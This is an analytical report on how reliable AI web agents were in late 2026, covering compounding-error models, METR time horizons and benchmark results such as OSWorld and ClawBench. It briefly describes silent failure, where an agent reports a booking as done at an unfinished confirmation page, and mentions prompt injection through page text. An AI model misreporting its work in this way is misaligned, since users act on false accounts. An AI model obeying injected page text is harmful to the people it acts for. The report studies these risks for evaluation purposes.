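# Are current AI assistants reliable enough to act for people on the open web?

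## What web-enabled assistants do, and what "reliable enough" means

An AI assistant is a product that a person asks for help in ordinary language. Early assistants could only reply. Those on sale in December 2026 can also search the web, open pages, fill in forms, buy things and send messages. An assistant acts as an agent when it takes a series of actions with tools. "Agent" also refers to the language model inside the assistant that picks the actions. The open web is the public web, made up of sites that neither the user nor the assistant's developer controls. These sites change without notice and sometimes try to keep software out.

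People disagree about how far to trust agents on the open web. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a global study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI. This worry covered made-up facts, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them.

### How an agent acts on a page

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It has no mouse or keyboard, so a program around it, called the harness, has to supply them. *Computer use*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes a four-step cycle in which the model never connects to the computer directly. The model issues a request such as "take screenshot", and the harness turns it into a real operation.

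1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a picture of the current screen.
2. The model returns an action, such as a click, a scroll or some typing.
3. The harness carries out the action.
4. The harness captures the changed screen and sends it back, and the model chooses again.

The cycle ends when the model returns an ordinary reply instead of an action. Google's *Computer use* and OpenAI's *Computer use* describe nearly the same steps. In a single turn of an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model writes that it will open the web browser to find a picture of a cat, requests a left click at the screen coordinates 512, 742, and then requests a screenshot. Anthropic defines the "agent loop" as the repetition of these steps without input from the user, so nobody has to be present while it runs.

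Reliability depends partly on how the model issues actions and how it receives pages. A model can return several actions at once, which the harness runs in order. This saves time, but the model chooses the later actions before seeing the screen they will act on. According to OpenAI's description of its 2025 product ChatGPT agent, in VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*, the model chooses between a text browser and a visual one. Text can include labels that site builders write for blind visitors' screen readers. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows browser agents on his weblog, noted that OpenAI asked site owners to add such labels because its Atlas browser relied on them to interpret buttons, menus and forms. So the agent may be working from a rather different page than the one a person sees.

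### One errand, from the request to the last click

Suppose a traveller holds a ticket for Thursday's 9:10 train. She asks her assistant to move her to a later train that still arrives before one o'clock, and to email her colleague Priya the new arrival time. The assistant must open the train company's site, sign in, find the booking, choose to change it, read the list of trains, pick one, pay any difference in fare and confirm. Then it must open her mail, find Priya's address, write the message and send it. This takes perhaps twenty or thirty turns of the cycle.

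*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) sorts the failures of web agents into four kinds, all of which could happen on this errand. In an observation failure, the agent gets an incomplete or garbled view of the page. For example, the site may load five trains at a time, and the best one never appears on the screen. In a grounding failure, the agent intends the right action but applies it to the wrong element. Every train in the list has an identical "Select" button, and the agent clicks one row too low. In an execution failure, the action does not take effect because the page was still loading or the login had expired. In a decision failure, the agent sees everything it needs and still chooses badly, for example by taking the cheapest train even though it arrives at 1:20.

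At the end of the errand, many booking sites show a page that looks like a confirmation but still requires one more click. If the agent stops there and tells the traveller that her ticket is changed, that is a silent failure, meaning a run that fails while the agent reports success. The traveller finds out at the station, and meanwhile Priya has a correctly addressed email with the arrival time of a train her colleague isn't booked on.

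Page design also affects how reliable an assistant is. Elnaffar and Rashidi built two versions of an online shop with the same goods, prices and stock, and added explicit labels and machine-readable product data to one of them. Three models attempted five tasks ten times each on both versions. On the plain shop, 74 of 150 runs (49%) met every main requirement of the task; on the labelled shop, 134 did. Much of the shortfall on the plain shop came from runs that reached the right product or page but extracted only part of the information. The models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast) are old by now, so the 49% doesn't show how well agents perform in late 2026, but the gap between the two shops is still informative because only the pages differed.

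### Reading, writing and supervision

A read task only gathers information, such as which trains arrive before one o'clock and what they cost. A write task changes something, for example by placing an order, making a booking or sending a message. The traveller's errand starts as a read task and becomes a write task when the agent confirms the new ticket.

The distinction matters because a person can discard a bad answer, whereas a bad purchase or email has already taken effect. But it is an imperfect guide to danger. A user may act on a wrong answer, and merely reading a page exposes an agent to prompt injection, where the agent mistakes text in a page, email or file for an instruction. Some mistakes in write tasks are also easy to undo, such as putting the wrong brand of rice in a shopping basket before paying.

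Developers build products around the same distinction. OpenAI's dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, use read-only tools to look for useful work in the background. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

That pause is an approval step, where the agent must stop until a person agrees to the next action. In Google's version for developers, a separate safety system can mark a proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. If an action needs confirmation, Google requires the harness to ask the user first and to drop the action if the user refuses.

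In supervised use, a person watches the agent work or must approve its important steps. In unattended use, the agent finishes the task alone and the person sees only the result. Real use often falls between the two, and an approval step gives less supervision than it may seem to. A traveller who approves a payment sees the train and the fare, but not the better train that the agent missed ten steps earlier. Unless she checks the timetable herself, she has no reason to suspect that it exists.

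Google's documentation for a preview developer tool, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduced in June, recommends close supervision for important tasks and advises developers not to use the tool for critical decisions, sensitive data or "actions where serious errors cannot be corrected". The warning doesn't cover Google's consumer products, but they have to perform the same kind of action on the same web.

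### What is on sale in late 2026

Chat assistants with search are the most familiar product. They run queries, read the results and write an answer, usually with links, so nearly all their work on the web is reading. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many of them use it to research products and decide what to buy.

Browser agents click and type as well. Google's Auto Browse, a Chrome feature for paying subscribers, handles multi-step web tasks. Kanchwala writes in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that it can fill in forms, compare pages and put together grocery orders. Sood (2026) reports in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* that it asks for confirmation before certain sensitive actions. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension works inside the user's own browser. In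 August 2026, Anthropic also added a separate browser to Claude Cowork, its desktop product for office work. That browser can fill in a form or pull numbers from a dashboard, and Anthropic says in *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* that nothing carries over from the user's own browser unless the user chooses to share it. OpenAI's counterpart, ChatGPT Work, had gained a cloud browser shortly before, as Voorhees notes in *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork*.

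Personal agents have standing access to mail, files and other accounts. Each of OpenAI's dots runs on a separate cloud computer with its own browser and keeps working while the user is away. Plugins link dots to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Since November 2026, dots can also pay for things, at first only for American subscribers to the Pro plan. For every purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). OpenAI expects this requirement to loosen, and over time it wants users to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or period.

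These products are becoming less distinct. Anthropic has begun to merge its chat assistant with Cowork and promises in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that the user keeps "the final say".

Hands-on accounts of such products go out of date quickly. When Willison tried the agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025, he compared it to watching a first-time computer user learn to use a mouse. Its automated tasks also tended to stop after a few minutes, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) noted when ChatGPT Work came out in July. OpenAI said ChatGPT Work can stay with a project for hours.

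Some companies block agents, however capable the model is. Constantin reported that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets, that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and that the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them too. OpenAI warned that sites may also block agents by accident, and that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases. For a traveller, an agent that cannot get into the train company's site has failed, and the cause makes little difference.

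### Counting successes

Agents do not always act the same way on the same request, so one trial shows little. Testers repeat tasks and report three measures. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt, averaged over attempts. Pass@k is the share it completes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it completes in all k attempts.

Suppose an agent attempts the train errand five times and succeeds four times. Its pass@1 is 80%. The five attempts form ten possible pairs. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. Four pairs include the failed attempt and the other six contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%.

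| Attempts counted (k) | pass@k: at least one success | pass^k: success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |

The zero in the corner is a harsh score because it comes from a small sample of five attempts. If the agent's true chance of success were 80% on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding five times in a row.

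The right figure depends on the job. Pass@k suits work that a person can easily repeat and check, like drafting a formula. It is a poor measure for buying train tickets, because a second attempt may buy a second ticket. For an errand someone delegates every week, pass^k is closer to what they care about.

### More than average success

An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose two agents each have a pass@1 of 80% on ten tasks. Agent A has an 80% chance of completing each task, while Agent B always completes eight and never completes the other two. Agent A's pass^5 is about 33%, and Agent B's is 80%. Agent B is more useful because its user can learn which two tasks to do herself.

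Rabanser and colleagues studied how engineers treat reliability in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and found four recurring requirements. The system should behave the same way under the same conditions. It should tolerate small changes, so an agent that understands "cancel my subscription" should also understand "end my plan". It should be possible to tell when the system is likely to fail, so when its confidence is 80%, it should succeed about 80% of the time. When it fails, the damage should be limited. An agent could do well on average and badly on any of these, so the group built separate measures for them.

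An average is a poor measure of whether an agent limits damage. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would get an excellent mean score. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave harm out of their overall reliability figure and treat it as a separate constraint. They also leave out deliberate attacks, which is reasonable for measuring ordinary faults, but a user on the open web needs protection from attacks as well as faults.

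Whether an agent is "reliable enough" depends on the task as well as the agent. People can tolerate one poor restaurant suggestion in ten, but not one mistaken rent payment in ten.

### The two claims

The case against general use is that an errand on the open web takes many actions, any of which can go wrong, often without any sign from the agent. The user has to check the work to know whether it went well, which uses up the time she hoped to save. If she doesn't check, she will sooner or later pay for the wrong ticket or send the wrong message. Some people also write web pages to mislead agents. The user could avoid these problems by doing the errand herself or asking the assistant only to look things up. The argument holds even if agents usually succeed, as long as they fail too often for the stakes and in ways that a user cannot foresee. It gets some support from Rabanser and colleagues,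 who found that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Willison went further in August 2025, when he called the whole idea of a browser extension that acts for its user "fatally flawed", mainly because of prompt injection.

Defenders of agents can grant nearly all of these failures and still hold that current assistants, with sensible limits, are good enough for much of what people do online. Much of that is reading, or ends in something a person can inspect or undo. If users keep the agent out of accounts it doesn't need, cap what it can spend, and make it stop before it pays or sends anything, most failures waste only a few minutes. People also misread timetables and email the wrong colleague, so perfection is the wrong standard. A user who declines all help from agents also gives up real benefits, including help with jobs she would otherwise struggle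 to finish.

Willison's experience can support either argument. In December 2025 he could not remember how he had set up a rule for his website, and he found his hosting service's control panel hard to navigate. Claude in Chrome found the rule in 1 minute 45 seconds. He called it "a very positive experience" but remained deeply sceptical of browser agents, and mentioned that he had watched this one "like a hawk". A defender can say that the agent did a useful job within sensible limits, and a critic can reply that it was a read task with an expert supervising. They disagree largely about what happens when the user is less expert or stops watching, and about whether the time saved is worth the effort of checking and the errors that get through.

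## The arithmetic of long tasks: how small errors add up

The case against general use starts with multiplying probabilities. Suppose an errand takes n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, and nobody can repair a mistake afterwards, then the errand succeeds only if every step does, which happens with probability pⁿ.

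An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 50-step errand about 61% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes about 95%. To complete 90% of such errands, it must get about 99.79% of its steps right, which is about one mistake in every 475 steps. The traveller's train errand takes only twenty or thirty steps, so an agent that gets 99% of steps right would finish it between 74% and 82% of the time.

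An agent that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right would score almost the same on a test of single clicks, but on a 50-step task the first fails about eight times as often.

### Testing the assumptions

Agents can notice and undo mistakes, which is the best reply to the argument that small errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 80% of its errors is as reliable as one that gets 99.8% right and repairs none, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 90%. On the train errand, an agent that clicks one row too low may see the wrong departure time on the next page and go back.

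How often agents recover from errors depends on whether they find out that something went wrong. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a collection of tasks on a virtual desktop. An agent built on GPT-5 completed 57.6% of tasks on a single attempt and 64.5% with up to five retries after a failure. When a simulated user also explained what had gone wrong, it completed 73.0%. But the simulated user drew on the test's own grading. A train company's website has no such grading, so an agent that fails there without any sign of an error has no reason to try again.

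Some failures in the same experiment don't fit the formula. Clearer instructions alone, with no retries, raised the agent's success rate to 68.1%. An agent that misreads the request at the start can carry out every later step perfectly and still fail, and that risk doesn't compound as the task gets longer.

Irreversible actions push the result back towards pⁿ, because r is zero for an error that nobody can undo. They also make some repairs costly, because an agent that cancels a wrong ticket may lose the fare. An approval step can catch some of these errors before they take effect.

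Steps also differ in difficulty, which lowers the chance of completing a task for a given average success rate per step. If an agent always gets 49 steps of an errand right and gets one other step right half the time, its average is still 99% per step, but it completes the errand 50% of the time instead of the 61% expected if every step were 99% reliable. If the hard step is a login page, making the agent better at reading timetables won't raise its success rate on the errand.

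Correlated errors, by contrast, can raise the success rate on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of all websites and 98.1% on the other half. It again averages 99%, but its success rate over 50 steps is about 67%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer errands. However, an agent that misread a page once may misread it again when it checks its work, which makes recovery less likely.

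The formula also treats p as fixed regardless of task length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. The model attempted each of 100 chains eight times at each length. It got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model showed a larger drop at greater lengths.

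The test used arithmetic without a browser, so we can infer little about booking trains from the size of the effect. Its direction is still bad news for long errands, but Zhao also found a partial remedy. When the model received steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. A user could similarly split an errand at a point where she can check the results so far, such as after the agent has picked a train and before it opens her mail.

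### The half-life model

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, extended the multiplication from steps to whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The paper uses data from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

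Ord's proposal is that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Statisticians call such a chance a hazard rate. If T is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

success = 2^(−t/T)

so T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

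Setting the success rate 2^(−t/T) equal to q and solving for t gives the horizon for any success rate q, t = T × log₂(1/q), where T is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 T, and the 99% horizon is about 0.0145 T, or one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of November 2026, puts T at up to 27 hours for the best public models, on largely software tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Under the half-life model, an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, or more than three working days, would complete 80% of tasks that take about 8.7 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 23 minutes.

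Ord found that his curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own, which has one more adjustable number. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard, they would have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. They may have been better at repairing mistakes, or the data may have mixed strong and weak performers, which also flattens the curve.

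Agents may also be getting better at recovering from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the conference version of METR's original paper, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes.

### How the model compares with METR's curve

METR fits a different curve to each model's results:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

The extra number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If T is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is T × (1/4)^(1/β), so two agents with the same T but different β can have quite different 80% horizons. This curve also suggests another explanation for why agents fail at long tasks. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as something like a chess rating, so a longer task is like one stronger opponent, whereas in Ord's model it is like a longer series of equally strong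 opponents that the agent must survive.

METR has published enough 80% horizons to test the half-life model. Ord's paper gives the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and implies an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

| Model | 50% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | 80% horizon under the half-life model |
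|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | a little over 1 h | 3.9 h |

The half-life model overestimates the 80% horizon in all three cases, and by a wide margin for Opus 4.6. Part of that gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. From a 50% horizon of 9 hours, the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, a much smaller error than before.

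Still, the failures on easy tasks really happened, and somebody delegating a ten-minute errand should care about them more than about the 50% horizon.

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds an exponent k to the model, so that the probability of success is 2^(−(t/T)^k). When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. Agents then do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. With T at 27 hours and k at 0.6, the 80% horizon drops from 8.7 hours to about 4, and the 99% horizon drops from 23 minutes to under 1.5.

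Ord noted that Hamilton's curve put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implied, and that there was not enough data to tell which was right. He called horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could swing the result. Even the 50% horizon can be imprecise when a model nears the limit of the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours.

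Zhao disputes that these curves reveal how the hazard changes within a task. Each task could have a constant hazard that is higher for harder tasks. As length increases, the agent would soon fail nearly all the hard tasks, and its remaining successes would be mostly on easy ones. Overall success would then fall more slowly than any single half-life predicts, and the hazard would appear to decline although it is constant within each task. Ord had himself raised this possibility in 2025. Zhao proved that curves of METR's kind with β at or below 1 can always arise this way, so the curve alone cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail after working for an hour without failing.

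METR's results show large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant will complete a particular errand.

### From software to web errands

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can check. Errands on the web often have none of these features. The traveller may prefer a window seat, or a train that avoids a station she dislikes, without having said so. A programmer's agent can run its code to see whether it works, but an agent that books the wrong train usually gets the same confirmation page as one that books the right train.

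Progress also appears to be faster on tasks whose results are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not extend to other tasks. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

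In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) makes a harsher comparison, between OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI and horizons extrapolated from METR's. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons itself and critics have objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But a gap this large is hard to explain away entirely, and it appeared in the kind of technical work that models do best.

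Human time may also be the wrong unit for measuring web tasks. METR says agents are fast at software partly because they take fewer actions than people, often writing in one go what a programmer would build up in stages. Websites allow few such shortcuts, because an agent must open the menu, wait for the page and click the button. A task that takes a person ten minutes may therefore give an agent more chances to fail if it involves browsing rather than programming.

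METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including computer use. METR found similar exponential growth there but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

That range makes a large difference to an agent's chance of completing a short errand. Suppose the train errand takes a person ten minutes. If the 27-hour horizon applied to it, the agent's chance of success would be 99.6% under the half-life model and 97% under the version with k at 0.6. If the horizon for web errands were a hundred times shorter, at about 16 minutes, those figures would be 65% and 60%. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would need about two years to close a hundredfold gap, if their horizons on the web grow as fast as their horizons in software.

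## Tests on copied websites and on live ones

The estimates for the train errand ranged from 60% to 99.6% because nobody has a well-measured time horizon for web tasks. Researchers can avoid that extrapolation by testing an agent directly, giving it a set of web tasks and counting how many it completes.

Some researchers test agents on virtual desktops or copied sites, which are self-hosted imitations of websites. Others use live sites, which are public websites that change and can have logins and defences against bots. Scores depend heavily on the test. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84% on one test and completed 21% of the tasks on another.

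### Fixed starts and scripted checks

WebArena and OSWorld, both from 2024, set the pattern for tests on copies. By the count of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, WebArena has 812 tasks on five self-hosted sites. OSWorld's virtual desktop, from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has a browser, a spreadsheet and other common programs. Epoch AI inspected all 361 OSWorld tasks that testers normally use. A run goes like this:

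1. The tester restores the machine to a fixed starting state, for example with a slide presentation open.
2. The agent receives an instruction, such as to duplicate the last two slides.
3. The agent works until it decides that it has finished.
4. A script compares the final state of the machine with a target state.

The script does not check the steps the agent took. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes these only if it reports that they are impossible.

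On copied websites, every agent gets the same task, and no real shop receives an unwanted order. But testers usually estimate pass@1, the chance that an agent succeeds on a given attempt, from a single run of each task.

Scripts also score some tasks incorrectly. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to look up rental cars at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month". The script fails any agent that doesn't set both times to noon, although noon isn't in the instruction. In another, the agent has to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, and the script accepts any smaller zoom level, even if the cells are too small to read.

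### Short tasks are close to saturated

When OSWorld appeared, the best agent completed about 12% of its tasks. By June 2026, the scores on OSWorld-Verified, a 2025 revision, were 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5, according to a table in R&D World (2026) drawn from the developers' own documents. The human baseline is 72%, measured on the original version.

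Agents have therefore passed the human baseline, but that baseline was low. The human testers were college students, some of whom probably had to learn unfamiliar programs as they went. They also faced ambiguous instructions and broken tasks. XLANG Lab repaired some of these in its 2025 revision, which fixed more than 300 problems, including tasks that had stopped working because websites had changed.

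Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors, so a score of 85% leaves little room for improvement. Small differences between the top models therefore mean little.

OSWorld also measures browsing less well than its scores suggest. Epoch AI found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks entirely with typed commands, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30% with short programs. The train company's site has no command line. Most OSWorld tasks also take fewer than ten actions, far fewer than the train errand.

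It is harder to say how close agents are to saturating WebArena, because developers no longer feature it consistently. Anthropic left it out of the comparison table for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026.

### Longer work on copied sites

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the same laboratory, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original. Its 31 copied web services include mailboxes, a bank and a visa application portal. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial, read the right amount from untidy receipts, trace the order through a mailbox and a bank account, and ask a simulated user about an inconsistency. While it works, a new email arrives and changes the task.

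With a limit of 500 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 about 13%. On the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero. The tasks were feasible, since two people had worked through each one before it entered the test.

Agents forgot constraints in the request, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. Basic clicking rarely caused failures. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. This weakens the best reply to the compounding argument, because that reply relies on agents catching their mistakes.

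*OSWorld 2.0* also gives partial credit, using an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the credit while completing 20.6% of the tasks, so it must have averaged about 43% on the tasks it failed. Partial scores can guide developers, but a partly correct expense claim is of no use to an employee.

The best scores from late 2026 are all partial ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives results for the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, a later version:

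| Model | Partial score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

These scores are consistent with very different rates of full completion, even though they look close to the maximum. If Fable 5.2 earned 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed, as Opus 4.8 did on the earlier version, it completed about 81% of the tasks. If it earned 80% of the credit on them, because stronger models fail nearer the end, it completed about 47%.

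Test conditions also change scores by several points. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on an August 2026 version with simulated delays, about seven points below the figure in Anthropic's table.

### Looking things up on live sites

By early 2025, developers were reporting scores of 80% to 90% on WebVoyager, a set of read tasks on 15 live sites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue and colleagues, 2025) then tested leading agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and reported that many of them did much worse than their earlier scores had suggested.

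Agents have since caught up. According to CodingFleet's *The Two Titans of May 2026*, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 84% on Online-Mind2Web. But Zhang and colleagues class the benchmark's tasks as read-only, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can safely place an order.

Scores fall again when read tasks are harder. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) has 870 data-analysis tasks for 29 websites. Some require only a single figure, while others require the agent to combine data from several pages, analyse them and post the result. With GPT-4o, the open-source harness Browser Use had completed about 81% of WebVoyager tasks, but it completed 12.9% of WebDS tasks (rounded up to 15% in the paper's abstract). With the newer GPT-5.1, it completed 22.2% of WebDS tasks overall and 38.1% of the easy ones.

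Six people with data-science experience reached about 90%, with up to 30 minutes per task. They attempted only tasks that had a reference answer, so the comparison isn't exact, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the gap. A careful person would have caught some of the agents' mistakes. For example, one agent needed data from the American Public Transportation Association but went to the American Physical Therapy Association.

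GPT-5.1 is now about a year old, and WebDS has no results for the leading models of late 2026. WebRetriever, which covers 800 live sites, has results for slightly newer models. In its end-to-end format, an agent must use a site's own menus and filters to find one answer that a grader can check exactly, such as Ireland's consumer price index for June 2022. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) reproduces the WebRetriever leaderboard, which Claude Opus 4.8 leads with 47%.

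Opus 4.8 has now appeared in four tests:

| Test | Setting | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Live sites | Mostly looking things up | 84% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Virtual desktop | Short chores | 83% |
| WebRetriever, end to end | Live sites | Finding one exact answer | 47% |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Copied sites and desktop | Long jobs across several programs | 21% completed |

The length of the task and the strictness of the grading seem to affect scores at least as much as whether the site is copied or live. Scores on copied sites are not consistently higher than scores on live ones.

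### Everyday errands with the last click blocked

Write tasks are hard to test on live sites because a successful agent would order real groceries and apply for real jobs. ClawBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, avoids this problem. It has 153 everyday tasks, including shopping, booking appointments, applying for jobs and requesting insurance quotes, on 144 live platforms.

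The researchers asked people which websites they used regularly and what they did there, then turned the suggestions into tasks. A person completed each task in a recorded browser, and the researchers identified the message from the browser to the site that would have made the order or application final. An agent later attempts the task on the real site. When it sends a matching message, the researchers' software copies the contents and blocks the message before it reaches the site.

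The agent acts for an invented person, Alex Green, who has an address, a CV, a working mailbox and a payment card that doesn't work. The instructions give the agent full permission to act for him and tell it not to ask for confirmation, so ClawBench tests unattended use. Each run lasts at most 30 minutes.

A judge model, meaning a language model that grades another model's run, compares the agent's recording with the human one and decides whether the agent passed. The results for eight models were poor:

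| Model | Tasks completed | Median time | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 9.9 min | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 10.4 min | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 28.9 min | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 12.0 min | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 9.6 min | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 15.5 min | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 3.3 min | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 7.6 min | $0.11 |

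The people took a median of 4.4 minutes. With 153 tasks and one run each, the 95% interval for Sonnet 4.6's completion rate is roughly 26% to 41%, so its lead over Qwen 3.5 could be luck. Sonnet 4.6 completed 44% of daily-life tasks, 23% of travel tasks and 19% of work tasks. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks, and no task was completed by all eight.

### Can the judge be trusted?

Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge model, but it doesn't seem to have favoured itself. Human reviewers passed 34.6% of its runs, slightly more than the judge did, and agreed with the judge on 93% of verdicts.

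For GPT-5.4, the judge and the people agreed on 85% of runs, but only on failures, which made up most of the runs. The percentages imply that the judge passed 10 runs, the people passed 13, and they disagreed on 23. Since 10 and 13 add up to 23, they cannot have passed any of the same runs. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the people 92% of the time. GPT-5.4's score is low by either count, but the judge's verdicts are almost useless for telling which tasks it completed.

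The scoring was also more generous than "tasks completed" suggests. An agent could pass without sending the final message if it had done everything up to an accepted stopping point, such as a demand for a phone number. Across all eight models, the judge passed about 215 of 1,224 runs, but only 111 runs triggered the block on the final message. So at least 100 of the passes, nearly half, stopped before the final message.

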